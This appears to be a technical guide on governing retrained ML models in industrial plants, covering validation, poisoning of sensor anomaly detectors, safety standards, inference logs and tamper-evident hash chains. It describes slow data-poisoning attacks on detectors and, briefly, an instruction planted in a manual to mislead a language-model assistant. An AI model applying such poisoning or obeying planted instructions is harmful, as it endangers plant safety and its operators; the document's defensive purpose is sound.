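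The data check in step 1 rejects 8 to 12% of data packages. A package needs at least 1,000 samples, and at least 20% of its samples must survive the removal of outliers. The overlap between its readings and the product's specification must also fall between a minimum and a maximum, because the policy needs examples near the limits as well as good ones. If a part may measure 9.8 to 10.2 millimetres and the middle half of the measurements runs from 9.9 to 10.05, the overlap is 0.15 out of 0.4, or 37.5%. None of these rules tests whether the readings are true. The outlier rule is also loose, since a package can lose 80% of its samples and still pass.

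#### How often models change

The system averages 3.2 retraining cycles per product per quarter, and 78% of the retrained models pass their tests. If that average applies to every pair, 200 pairs would go through about 640 cycles a quarter, or about seven a day.

Changes to equipment or the process triggered 68% of the retraining cycles, and deteriorating performance triggered the other 32%, so a reliable maintenance log may prompt more useful retraining than drift statistics do.

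The PID controller always runs in parallel with the policy. It takes over if the policy is unavailable, if the policy's setpoints are out of range, or if an operator overrides the policy. Gu and colleagues report that the controller has taken over while models were being replaced and during one early installation, when the setpoints went beyond what operators found comfortable, and that production continued each time.

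#### The operator-trust test

When the software ranks control policies, half the weight in the score goes to a penalty for setpoints that differ from those the operators used. The company tested the penalty by turning it off at one plant for six months. Operators then overrode 23% of the installed policies, although every policy had met the technical thresholds.

The test covered only 15 policies. No whole number of policies out of 15 makes 23%, since three would be 20% and four 27%. With so few policies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 55%. The result shows that operators reject some technically acceptable policies, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how many.

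The penalty favours existing practice even when the process has changed and the old setpoints are wrong. The paper also defines it using an average difference, so a policy that is 5 degrees too high half the time and 5 degrees too low the other half could go unpenalised.

#### What the results support

The paper measures stability with the process capability index, which is the distance from the average result to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations. The index averaged 2.63 without control, 3.05 with a tuned PID controller and between 3.37 and 3.81 with the control policies. The headline improvement of 28 to 45% is relative to uncontrolled operation, which the physics model simulated. The gain over the PID controller, 10 to 25%, is more relevant to a plant that already has one.

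Liveline attributes no safety incidents to its models. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that all the figures come from Liveline's own dashboards and from polymer processing.

The paper doesn't describe model signing or a tamper-evident log. Its tests compare model performance, but nothing it describes would show that the policy running on a line is the one that passed. Because policies are replaced several times a day, staff would be unlikely to notice an unauthorized replacement.

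### Shadow running and staged release

A plant can learn more about a new model by running it in shadow mode before giving it control. The new model receives the live readings and calculates doses, which the software stores, but the old model still controls the pump. At the waterworks this gives 1,440 pairs of doses a day to compare. Where the two models disagree most, a jar test can show which is closer to the right dose.

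Shadow running tests the new model's calculations on real inputs, including missing signals and wrong units. It cannot show what the new doses would have done to the water. If the inputs include turbidity after settling, that reading reflects the old model's doses, so the test also doesn't show how the new model would respond to its own dosing errors.

In a staged release, the new model is given control in steps. Operators might first apply its doses by hand for two weeks. The model could then control the pump within 2 milligrams per litre of the old model's dose, and later within the full limits. Each step should last much longer than the four hours the water takes to pass through treatment.

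Companies with many similar machines can instead use a canary release, which means trying a new version on one machine first. Rauh and colleagues call for this kind of controlled rollout in their factory lifecycle, with approval gates and a rollback procedure. None of the 11 published lifecycles they reviewed met all seven of their criteria, and coverage was weaker for the constraints of plant equipment. Liveline could test a policy on one of its ten lines, but a waterworks with a single treatment stream has no other stream on which to test a new model.

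#### Too few storms

A single plant also experiences few of the events that matter most. Suppose a new model handles two storms without failure. If its failure rate per storm is p, the chance of two successes is (1 − p)², which equals 5% when p = 1 − √0.05, or about 78%. Two successes therefore do not rule out, at 95% confidence, a model that fails in three storms out of four.

The model would have to handle 29 storms without a failure to bring that upper bound below 10%. If the 50 storm hours in the two-year table came from five storms, 29 storms would take almost 12 years at the same rate. The thousands of storm minutes in the table do not help much, because minutes from the same storm are not independent tests.

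Testing a new model on data from old storms is quicker than waiting for a new one, provided engineers keep at least one storm out of training, which leaves fewer to train on. Storms recorded at other waterworks would add variety, but those plants have different sensors and raw water. A plant that retrains often should therefore rely on dose limits and a tested fallback during storms, since no version will be in service long enough for engineers to learn whether it handles them reliably.

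### How retraining can make false data normal

Automatic retraining can also make a model accept a fault. Suppose algae add 1 NTU a week to the turbidimeter's readings, and an anomaly detector raises an alarm when readings are more than 3 NTU from normal. Without retraining, the detector would raise the alarm in the fourth week. If the software retrains the detector every week on the latest readings, each week's readings are only 1 NTU above the new normal, and no alarm sounds. After ten weeks the detector treats an error of 10 NTU as normal.

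Training only on readings that raised no alarm keeps out sudden changes but still admits slow ones, because no single week's readings change enough to raise an alarm. An intruder who controls a sensor could exploit this weakness. That would be harder to repair than accidental contamination of the original training data, because the false readings keep arriving.

#### Two studies that disagree

Moshe Kravchik worked on two studies of this risk in 2020 that reached different conclusions. Both tested autoencoders on the SWaT data, as Ozbek and colleagues later did. Both studies assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector and could falsify a sensor's readings, but could not send different values to the controller and the detector.

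*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) concluded that the detector was resilient to poisoning. A follow-up, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021), found that poisoning usually worked.

| | Kravchik and Shabtai | Kravchik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks to conceal | Ten from the dataset | Seven, recreated on normal data |
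| Signals in the detector | Two at first, then four for some attacks | Three or four |
| Result | None concealed at full size, four at reduced size | Six or seven concealed, depending on the detector's settings |
| Effect of defences | More signals or a lower alarm threshold stopped all four | Defences raised the attacker's effort and stopped some attacks |

The size of the attacks explains part of the difference. Many attacks in the first study pushed a reading far outside the range of the training data, for example to 1.8 on a scale where normal values ran from 0 to 1. The follow-up had no record of the true readings during the attacks, so it applied similar changes to normal data. The resulting false values stayed closer to the normal range.

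Both studies gave the detector the same four signals for two attacks on the same water tank, so the number of signals does not explain why their results differed. The first study could not conceal even a much smaller version of either attack, while the follow-up concealed both. The studies differed in several other ways, including how the data was scaled, and it is unclear from the papers which difference mattered.

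A plant should plan around the follow-up study's result, because one successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed search for one. But neither study tested a live plant, and few attackers would know a detector's exact weights. Kravchik and colleagues also note that the attacker often needed more false data than the original training set contained, which gives staff time to notice the attack.

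#### Defences and later findings

The follow-up tested three defences:

- **A lower alarm threshold.** This increased the amount of false data needed and made some attacks impossible. On this dataset the threshold could fall from 0.2 to 0.05 without false alarms, but another plant might have less room.
- **Longer sequences of readings.** A detector that examines 30 time steps together is harder to mislead than one that examines two. The longer sequences reduced the F1 score slightly, from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831.
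- **Two detectors in parallel.** One examined short sequences and the other long ones, and either could raise an alarm. In one test on artificial signals, the attacker needed 62 batches of false data to mislead the pair, compared with eight and five for the detectors separately.

The pair still failed in the end, so these measures mainly buy time.

Later work has not resolved the disagreement. Ozbek and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that attacks on the training of plant detectors had received much less direct study than attacks on finished ones. They found that PCA lost little accuracy when trained on contaminated data, but they tested only one contaminated training set. They also cite earlier research in which deliberately designed poisoning distorted PCA detectors, so a method that tolerates accidental contamination may still be vulnerable to an attacker. Kuppa and Le-Khac built a drift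 detector to resist changes made by an attacker and reported good results, but they tested it on computer-network data.

The waterworks can add a simpler defence by comparing each new model with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor. If each monthly retraining may change the dose at 42 NTU by up to 0.5 mg/L, the dose could move by 6 mg/L in a year while every model passes the comparison with its predecessor. A limit of 2 mg/L from the original approved model would stop the cumulative change after four such steps. A real change in the river would trigger the same limit, and an engineer would then have to find the cause before approving a new reference.

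The test data need the same protection. If the software draws test data from recent readings, false values will appear in both training and testing, and the model will pass. The plant should keep a test set from before automatic retraining began and add jar test results to it.

### Change approval and the US grid

Few engineers could properly review seven retraining cycles a day. Plants that retrain this often have to approve the retraining process itself, including its data sources, code, tests and limits, and review individual models only when they fall outside what was approved. The waterworks replaces its model only a few times a year, so it can keep the two-person approval for each release.

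Rules for the US power grid are moving in a similar direction. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and its CIP-010 standard governs changes to computer systems. The version in force requires companies to keep a baseline for each system, listing its operating system or firmware, installed and custom software, open ports and patches. Companies must authorise changes to the baseline and update it within 30 days.

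NERC's *CIP-010-5* drops the compulsory baseline and requires companies to authorise changes that alter the behaviour of certain cyber security controls. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024) explains that a fixed list loses value when software installs and updates itself.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the new version on March 19, 2026, in an order that took effect on May 26. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) lets companies adopt the version early, at six, 12 or 18 months after the effective date, and makes it compulsory in 2028. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the compulsory date as April 1, 2028, but the order sets it at the start of the first quarter that begins at least 24 months after the effective date, which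 would be July 1.

The new wording leaves some doubt about whether the rule covers changes to models. Replacing the weights of a model that balances load could change how power flows without altering any security control, so the change would seem to fall outside the rule. But the standard lists software updates among the changes that may alter a control, so whether the rule applies may depend on whether a company treats weights as software or as data. For a retrained anomaly detector, the closest comparison is anti-malware software. NERC says that routine updates to the software's list of known threats need no authorisation, but changes to how the software works do.

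Other provisions suit frequent retraining better. Acceptable evidence includes a record that authorises a system to make changes automatically. NERC also set no deadline for authorisation, so that a company can make an emergency change first and authorise it afterwards. This could allow an urgent rollback. Before installing software, companies must verify its source and integrity if the supplier provides a way to do so, and a signed model would meet that requirement.

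For the most critical systems, companies must test a change before it goes live and document how the test environment differs from the real one. These tests cover security controls, so a model that passes them could still make bad decisions about the grid.

### Functional-safety standards

Functional safety concerns equipment that must respond correctly to prevent harm, such as a system that closes a valve when pressure rises too high. The main international standard, IEC 61508, requires engineers who change safety software to analyse the effects and repeat the relevant checks, which is hard to do when a model is retrained every few weeks.

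At the lowest of IEC 61508's four safety integrity levels, a function that acts only when needed must fail less than one time in ten. By the storm calculation above, a plant would need 29 storms without failure to show this from experience alone, and each retraining would restart the count.

The published edition of the standard's software part dates from 2010. IEC registered the final text of a third edition for formal approval on June 1, 2026.

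Separate documents cover AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, addresses AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI used to develop safety functions. It is a technical report, so it describes methods but does not set requirements.

A planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements for AI in functional safety. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is needed because existing functional-safety standards do not fully address AI. The specification's three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. DIN, the German standards body, says on its project page *Artificial intelligence* that the requirements are for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. The part with examples was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed comments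 on it on April 11, 2026. The specification does not appear to have been published yet, so a plant cannot certify a model against it.

### Keeping the model outside the safety function

The usual solution is to leave the model out of the certified safety function. At the waterworks, a separate controller could measure the turbidity of the filtered water with its own instrument and close the outlet valve above a set limit. Engineers could then retrain the dosing model without recertifying the safety controller.

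This works only if the two are independent. If they shared a turbidimeter, one fouled lens could give both a false reading. If they shared a controller, an intruder could disable the protection along with the dosing, as happened at the US site where attackers overrode the safe operating limits. Liveline's PID controller is meant to keep the line running, whereas a safety function may have to stop it.

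A safety function also does not protect against every failure. For example, the outlet valve would not respond if a model used too much coagulant but the water stayed clear.

A new model can increase the danger even if nobody changes the safety function. Suppose the outlet valve fails to close 1% of the times it should. If cloudy water reaches the valve once a year, it will fail about once a century. If a retrained model lets cloudy water through every month, the valve will fail about once every eight years. IEC 61508 also applies different reliability targets when a safety function must act more than once a year, so the original certification may no longer hold. The waterworks should count how often the valve closes after each release, and treat an increase as a reason to take the new model out of service.

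## Recording what the model saw, advised and caused

If the outlet valve closes more often after a model release, the waterworks knows that something is wrong but not what. To find the cause, engineers have to reconstruct individual doses from the inference log, which records each output with its inputs, model version and time. In closed-loop use, the log should also record what happens to the output after it leaves the model, because the controller or an operator may change the dose before it reaches the pump.

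### Records that cannot replace an inference log

A security log records events such as logins and configuration changes. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with partners in eight other countries, lists details worth capturing, including the time, device, network addresses, user and command. Such a log could show that the model server contacted the controller at 14:10, but not which turbidity reading led to the dose.

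The historian stores readings but, because of compression, not always the ones the model received. It also doesn't record the model version unless somebody adds an entry for it.

An explanation is an estimate of why a model gave a particular output. One common kind assigns each input a share of the output by comparing the input with a reference value. Under the dosing formula, a reading of 42 NTU adds 11.7 milligrams per litre to the dose if the reference is the training average of 20 NTU, but subtracts 9.6 if the reference is a storm average of 60 NTU. Both explanations are arithmetically correct for the same model and the same dose.

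Explanations of a model's output can help engineers decide which sensor to check first. But if a dirty lens caused an overdose, an explanation would correctly attribute the dose to a high turbidity reading and not show that the reading was false. Engineers can calculate an explanation later from the stored inputs and model, but they cannot recover the inputs from an explanation. CISA and its partners encourage owners to explore explanation tools, but consider it an open question whether the tools are adequate for OT.

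### One complete entry

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) was still a draft when voting on it closed in February 2026. A plant can meanwhile choose its fields by asking what an investigator would need to know. Here is an entry from an invented afternoon on which the waterworks used too much coagulant:

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time and number | Sensors read at 14:09:58, model run at 14:10:00, entry 8,412 | In what order did things happen? |
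| Raw inputs and quality flags | Turbidity 72.5 NTU, flagged "good", and 19 others | What did the model server receive, and did any instrument signal a fault? |
| Processed inputs | Turbidity 3.5 after rescaling, and 19 others | Did the software convert the readings correctly? |
| Version | Hashes of the release manifest and the instrument settings | Which model, scaling constants and calibration were in use? |
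| Model output | 48.0 mg/L | What dose did the model choose? |
| Limit applied | Range 10 to 60 mg/L, dose unchanged | Did a limit alter the dose? |
| Operator action | None | Did a person alter the dose? |
| Command sent | 48.0 mg/L | What did the controller tell the pump to deliver? |
| Measured effect | Pump delivered 24 kg an hour at a flow of 500 m³ an hour | Did the pump obey, and did the treatment work? |

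Each of these fields is needed to answer the question beside it with confidence. The model server cannot fill in the last four by itself. The controller enforces the limits and drives the pump, so it has to report back what it did. The operator field should contain "none" when nobody intervened, because an empty field could also mean the software failed to record an intervention.

If a signal drops out, the entry needs both the fault flag and the value the software used instead. Otherwise an engineer might mistake the substituted value for a measurement.

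The pump's delivery can be measured within seconds, but the effect on the turbidity of the settled water can be measured only hours later. The software should add the later result as a new entry that refers to entry 8,412, and leave the original unchanged.

### Five causes of the same overdose

Suppose a sample that a technician collected by hand at 14:10 measures 42 NTU, so the right dose was 31.7 milligrams per litre. The level in the storage tank confirms that the pump delivered 48. The entry above fits a bad sensor. Other causes would have led to the same overdose but left different entries:

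| Cause | Turbidity reading | Model output | Dose after limits | Operator action | Command to pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sensor | 72.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 | None | 48.0 |
| Bad model | 42.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | None | 48.0 |
| Wrong limit (minimum set to 48) | 42.0 | 31.7 | 48.0 | None | 48.0 |
| Operator override | 42.0 | 31.7 | 31.7 | Set to 48.0 | 48.0 |
| Controller fault | 42.0 | 31.7 | 31.7 | None | 48.0 |

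An engineer reads each row from left to right and looks for the first wrong value. In the second case, the processed inputs help narrow down the cause. If the turbidity is 42 NTU before rescaling and 3.5 after it, the scaling constants are at fault. If the rescaled value is 1.47, which is correct, the engineer should look at the weights.

Only the hand-collected sample shows that the reading of 72.5 NTU was false. The log alone does not prove that the sensor was bad, because the same reading would be reasonable in a storm.

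Even with the sample, the plant can't tell from the log whether algae on the lens raised the reading or an intruder changed it on its way to the model server. Either would leave the same entry, with the same "good" flag. Somebody has to inspect the lens and compare the turbidimeter's own display or memory with the log. If a technician cleans the lens first, the plant may never find out which it was.

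### Replaying a dose

Replay means running the stored inputs through the stored version of the model and comparing the result with the logged output. In the bad-model case, a replayed dose of 48.0 would mean the approved model is faulty and the acceptance test missed the fault. A replayed dose of 31.7 would mean a different model was running, or the log entry is incomplete or false.

To replay a model's output, engineers should start from the raw inputs, so that the replay also repeats the rescaling. They also need everything else that influenced the output. Liveline's physics model, for example, uses the last 120 time steps, so a single step would not be enough to replay it.

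The rounding differences that make two training runs differ can also prevent a replay on a different computer from matching the original exactly. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven test calculations on three types of NVIDIA GPU. With an existing method that uses 32-bit arithmetic to limit rounding errors, none of the seven gave identical results on all three. The largest difference was about five millionths of the output's scale.

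For a dose of 48 milligrams per litre, an error of that size would be about 0.0002 milligrams per litre. The waterworks could therefore accept a replay within 0.01 milligrams per litre of the recorded dose, or five grams of coagulant an hour at the usual flow. It would need to explain any larger difference.

A replayed dose can match the original within tolerance and still lead to a different decision. Suppose the fallback controller takes over whenever the model's recommended dose exceeds 60 milligrams per litre. If the original computer calculated 59.9999 and the replay computer calculated 60.0001, the model would stay in control in the original run but not in the replay. Engineers should therefore compare the two doses before the software applies the threshold.

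Replay also lets engineers run a corrected model on the old inputs and list the doses it would have changed. As with shadow running, the result does not show how the changed doses would have affected the water.

### Clocks that disagree

Suppose the turbidity reading jumps at 14:10:00, the model raises the dose at 14:10:01 and the pump speeds up at 14:10:02. The controller's clock is 40 seconds slow, so it logs the change in pump speed at 14:09:22. When an engineer merges the logs, the pump seems to have sped up 39 seconds before the model raised the dose. The engineer may blame the controller or start looking for an intruder.

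If every clock is within e seconds of the true time, timestamps from two devices show the order of events only when the timestamps differ by more than 2e seconds. Uncorrected clocks drift steadily. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains about 1.7 seconds a day, or 52 seconds a month.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that all systems use one trustworthy time source, with others as backup, and that timestamps include milliseconds. They prefer Coordinated Universal Time because it has no daylight saving. A plant that logs local time may have two moments labelled 01:30 on one night each autumn. Each device should also log any correction to its clock so that investigators can detect tampering.

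Entry numbers can establish the order of events without relying on clocks. If the model server sends the number 8,412 with its recommended dose, and the controller stores that number with its command to the pump, the command must have come after the recommendation. This requires a protocol with room for an extra number.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 involved fast voltage increases and cascading disconnections of generators, according to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators. Investigators quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) could not determine the exact order of events, because many happened within a very short time and not all the data were synchronised accurately enough. They also could not identify why some generators had disconnected before the blackout, because the owners had no fault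 recordings.

A waterworks that changes its dose once a minute can usually manage with clocks accurate to a second, but a model that helps balance a power grid would need much more accurate ones.

### What to keep when there is too much data

The dosing model's log needs little storage. Twenty inputs of 8 bytes each, recorded once a minute, come to about 230 kilobytes a day. Even at 2 kilobytes per complete entry, a year's log is only about one gigabyte. The waterworks can keep every entry, and should store them without the historian's compression.

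Cameras are a different matter. Suppose the plant adds a model that watches the particles clump together. An uncompressed high-definition frame has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels of 3 bytes each, or about 6.2 megabytes. At 30 frames a second, that makes about 16 terabytes a day, some 70 million times as much as the sensor inputs. The plant has to discard most of it:

| Method | Storage | What the plant loses |
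|---|---|---|
| Compress the video to 5 megabits a second | 54 GB a day | Fine detail, so a replay may give a different output |
| Sample one frame a minute | 9 GB a day | Most events shorter than a minute |
| Keep one minute of video around each alarm | 11 GB per alarm | Failures that raise no alarm |
| Store a hash of each frame and discard the frame | 83 MB a day | The pictures |

If the log keeps one frame a minute, a ten-second problem has a one-in-six chance of appearing in it. Sampling at random moments prevents a fault that recurs every minute from always falling between samples.

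Triggered capture, the third method, needs a buffer that always holds the last 30 seconds or so of data, because the cause often comes before the alarm. It misses model errors that don't set off an alarm. The plant could combine it with random sampling, which would also supply ordinary frames for comparison.

A hash is useful only if somebody still has the frame. If the camera's manufacturer later supplies a copy, the hash can confirm that it is the one the model received, but it will not match a copy saved in another format. Hashing would be a poor choice for the 20 sensor readings because it would replace 160 bytes of usable data with 32 bytes that nobody could replay.

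### Logging without delaying control

If the model server had to finish writing each log entry before it sent the dose, a full disk could stop the dosing, so software designers often separate the two tasks. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* and found several systems that pass copies of inputs and outputs to a separate monitoring program. One, a cyber security system, handled 2,300 requests a second with a delay of about 50 milliseconds, and its monitoring detected drift within 18 seconds.

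However, a crash can destroy entries still waiting in memory, and those may be the ones an investigator most needs. The waterworks sends only one dose a minute, so its server has time to try writing each entry to its own disk before sending the dose. If the write fails or takes longer than a second, the server sends the dose anyway and raises an alarm. The gap in the entry numbers then shows how many entries are missing.

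ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that excessive logging can disrupt OT devices with little memory or computing power. They suggest supplementing the devices' own logs with separate sensors, and recording network traffic to and from devices that cannot produce logs. At the waterworks, captured traffic would also provide a second record of each dose value the server sent.

#### The model's own identity

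CISA and its partners recommend giving AI systems a separate logged identity, which matters most when an operator can also set the dose. If the model and the operators share an account, the controller's log shows a setpoint of 48.0 under the same account name whether the model or an operator chose it. An operator override and a bad model would be hard to tell apart. The identity should stay the same when engineers install a new release, since the version field already records that change.

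#### Who may read the log

A year of entries contains about 526,000 examples of how the model turns readings into doses. A thief could use them to train a copy, then search the copy for false readings that would produce a dangerously low dose.

CISA and its partners classify process measurements such as flow and pressure as short-lived data that can still reveal an organisation's activities, and warn that training a model on them may keep them accessible for longer. An inference log does this more directly because it stores the measurements themselves. It also records how each operator works, so staff may reasonably want to know who can read it. The plant should limit access to people who operate or investigate the model, and needs separate measures to detect changes to the log.

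### Extra fields for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can search documents and use other software, so its advice may depend on much more than sensor readings. Its log needs several additional fields:

- the complete prompt, including standing instructions and anything the software inserts automatically
- the text that the agent retrieved, because somebody may later edit the document
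- each tool call, with the details sent, the reply and the name of anyone who approved it
- the model version and the settings that control randomness.

Suppose the wrong minimum dose of 48 milligrams per litre came from an assistant that helps engineers with settings. The dosing model's log would show the wrong limit but not its source. The assistant's log might show that it had retrieved instructions for a weaker coagulant, or that an attacker had planted a false instruction in the manual. If the log didn't include the retrieved text, both cases would look like a mistake by the assistant.

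The agent may also write an account of its reasoning. The plant should keep this account as part of the output, but it may not describe what determined the advice.

Exact replay is much harder for agents than for the dosing model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When two candidates are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the texts can differ too much for a numerical tolerance to help. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), whose main results Cooper and colleagues summarise, changing only the type of GPU, the number of GPUs or the number of requests processed together made the outputs of models that write out their reasoning diverge within about 100 tokens on nearly every problem.

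Fixing the random seed does not solve this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server usually processes several users' requests together, and that the numerical result for one request can depend on the others in the batch. Cooper and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order of the arithmetic, and got identical results for their seven test calculations on all three GPU types. Their software does not cover every part of a language model, so a plant should store the agent's output and never rely on regenerating it.

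Effects of inputs missing from the record can also be mistaken for numerical differences. One model that Cooper and colleagues tested adds the current date to its instructions. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts that should have matched appeared to diverge between GPUs. They had to hold the date constant before they could measure the effect of the hardware. An investigator who stored only the engineer's question, and not the complete prompt, could blame the hardware for a difference caused by the prompt.

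### How much deployed systems record

No one appears to have published a count of industrial plants that keep complete inference logs. Studies of other organisations suggest that many teams collect some of the information but do not connect it.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 people from six organisations. Five groups monitored their models' inputs, six monitored the predictions, four the resulting actions and four the outcomes. The groups mostly monitored summaries, such as the share of missing values, but engineers cannot reconstruct a single dose from a daily average. Only one group used a description of the model in its monitoring, and only one used the version of the rules that turned predictions into actions.

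Leest and colleagues found that teams commonly stored versions but kept them apart from their monitoring data, so the last two figures do not mean that the other teams had no version records. One participant said that nobody automatically matched a configuration change with the sharp shift in data that followed it. Only one of the seven groups worked in industrial technology, and its monitoring was at an early stage.

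Practitioners interviewed for *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) came closer to a complete entry by storing inputs beside predictions and linking outputs to the configuration of the software that produced them. But developers often begin with print statements in experimental code and have to add structured logging when they prepare a model for use.

Evidence from public code is less direct. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 340 logging statements from 85 open-source projects. Of these, 73.2% recorded no metric, 14.1% recorded training settings and 5.0% recorded performance measures. The 73.2% could include statements that stored a model's input, and the study examined code rather than systems in service. Nirujan and colleagues cite a larger analysis of 53,925 repositories, which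 found that developers used experiment-tracking tools much more than tools for checking models after release.

The waterworks can test its log by picking one of last month's doses at random and asking an engineer who did not build the system to replay it.

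## Making the record tamper-evident

An engineer who replays a dose from last month trusts that nobody has edited the log since. Someone hiding the overdose in entry 8,412 could change the turbidity from 72.5 to 42 NTU and the dose from 48.0 to 31.7 milligrams per litre, then adjust the other fields to match. The new figures satisfy the dosing formula, so the replay would succeed, and nothing in an ordinary log file would reveal the edit.

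### What the term promises

A log is tamper-evident if someone who checks it can detect later changes, and tamper-proof if nobody can make them. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, aim only for detection because they consider it impractical to stop an attacker who controls the logging computer from altering or destroying its records. Specialists sometimes mix the terms. For example, Kelsey and Schneier (1999), in *Minimizing Bandwidth for Remote Access to Cryptographically Protected Audit Logs*, call their logs "tamperproof", although the design they build on detects changes without preventing them.

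An append-only log allows new entries and blocks changes to old ones, but an administrator can often turn that restriction off. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the entries but does not stop someone from deleting them or replacing the whole file with an older encrypted copy.

Detecting tampering also depends on someone checking the log. Crosby and Wallach point out that a log operator who knows that nobody will ever check a particular entry can change it freely.

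### A chain of three entries

A hash chain gives each entry a hash that also depends on the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous entry, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy hash that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the dose in tenths of a milligram per litre, and keeps the last three digits. The hash before entry 8,411 is 260.

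| Entry | Dose logged (mg/L) | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after someone changes 48.0 to 31.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,411 | 47.5 | 295 | 295 |
| 8,412 | 48.0 | 545 | 382 |
| 8,413 | 48.2 | 297 | 156 |

For entry 8,412, the calculation is 7 × 295 + 480 = 2,545, which leaves 545. With the false dose, it is 7 × 295 + 317 = 2,382, which leaves 382 and doesn't match the stored 545. If the forger replaces 545 with 382, entry 8,413 no longer matches, because its hash of 297 was calculated from 545. To hide the change, the forger would have to rewrite every later hash.

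The toy version has only 1,000 possible hashes, so a forger could easily find another false entry whose hash is also 545. This is not practical with SHA-256.

### An intruder who controls the logger

An intruder who controls the logging computer can easily rewrite every later hash. In the example, the intruder stores 295, 382 and 156, and the chain then has no mismatch. A hash chain on its own therefore reveals accidents and careless edits, but not tampering by a competent attacker.

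One remedy is to send the latest hash to a computer that the intruder cannot reach. If that computer received 297 at 14:11, the rebuilt chain, which ends in 156, will not match. Each copied hash protects only the entries up to that point, so if the waterworks sends a copy once an hour, an intruder can still rewrite up to 60 doses.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a way to protect the entries between copies. Their earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the steps:

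1. Before the log starts, the logging computer shares a secret key, A₀, with a trusted computer elsewhere.
2. For each entry, the logging computer calculates the chain hash and then a message authentication code, a short code that only someone with the current key can produce.
3. It hashes the key to get the next one, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases the old key.

Because nobody can run the hash backwards, an intruder who breaks in after entry 8,413 finds the key for the next entry but cannot recover the earlier ones. The intruder can delete entry 8,412 but cannot write a replacement with a valid code. The trusted computer still has A₀, so it can work out every key and check the whole log. The scheme also encrypts each entry under its own key, so the plant could let a vendor's engineer read the dosing entries but not the ones about operators.

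This protection depends on erasing old keys completely. Flash memory can retain data after a program overwrites it, and a server backup may contain old keys. The plant should keep the current key in a chip designed to hold secrets and leave it out of backups.

Anyone who has A₀ can forge entries as well as check them, so the waterworks should not give it to an outside inspector. Digital signatures avoid this problem, but Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011) note that they require a lot of computation by both the logger and the person checking the log.

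Sharif's draft proposes that the model server sign each output together with a sequence number and the hashes of the input and the weights, then add the signed record to a hash-chained trail. It recommends changing the signing key at least once a month. If the key changes monthly, an intruder who stole it on the last day of the month could re-sign about 43,000 earlier doses undetected, unless an outside copy of the chain exposed the change. The draft expired on October 2, 2026.

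### Merkle trees

To check one entry against the latest hash in a chain, an inspector needs something from every entry after it. A Merkle tree shortens the check by combining hashes in pairs. With eight entries, the logger does the following:

1. It hashes each entry, which gives H₁ to H₈.
2. It hashes neighbouring pairs, which gives H₁₋₂, H₃₋₄, H₅₋₆ and H₇₋₈.
3. It pairs those results to get H₁₋₄ and H₅₋₈.
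4. It hashes H₁₋₄ and H₅₋₈ together to get the root, R₈.

Changing any entry changes the root, so the logger has to sign and send out only the root.

#### Proving that one entry is in the log

Suppose an inspector has the signed root, R₈, and wants to check entry 3. The plant supplies the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of H₄, H₁₋₂ and H₅₋₈. The inspector hashes the entry to get H₃, then hashes H₃ with H₄ to get H₃₋₄, H₁₋₂ with H₃₋₄ to get H₁₋₄, and H₁₋₄ with H₅₋₈ to get a root. If this root equals R₈, the inspector knows, without seeing the other seven entries, that the log contained exactly that entry in that position.

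Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A day's 1,440 entries need a tree of 11 levels, which holds up to 2,048 entries, so a proof takes at most 11 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 352 bytes. For a year of entries, it takes at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed about 3 kilobytes to prove that a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million, whereas a hash chain would have needed an average of 40 million hashes.

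One day of the waterworks log is about 2.9 megabytes, small enough for an inspector to copy in full. The short proof still helps protect privacy. In a dispute over a delivery of coagulant, for example, the plant could prove one logged dose to the supplier without revealing the other 1,439.

#### Proving that the log has only grown

A consistency proof shows that a newer log still begins with all the entries of an older one. Suppose the inspector received the root R₆ = H(H₁₋₄, H₅₋₆) when the log had six entries. The log now has eight entries, and the plant sends H₁₋₄, H₅₋₆ and H₇₋₈.

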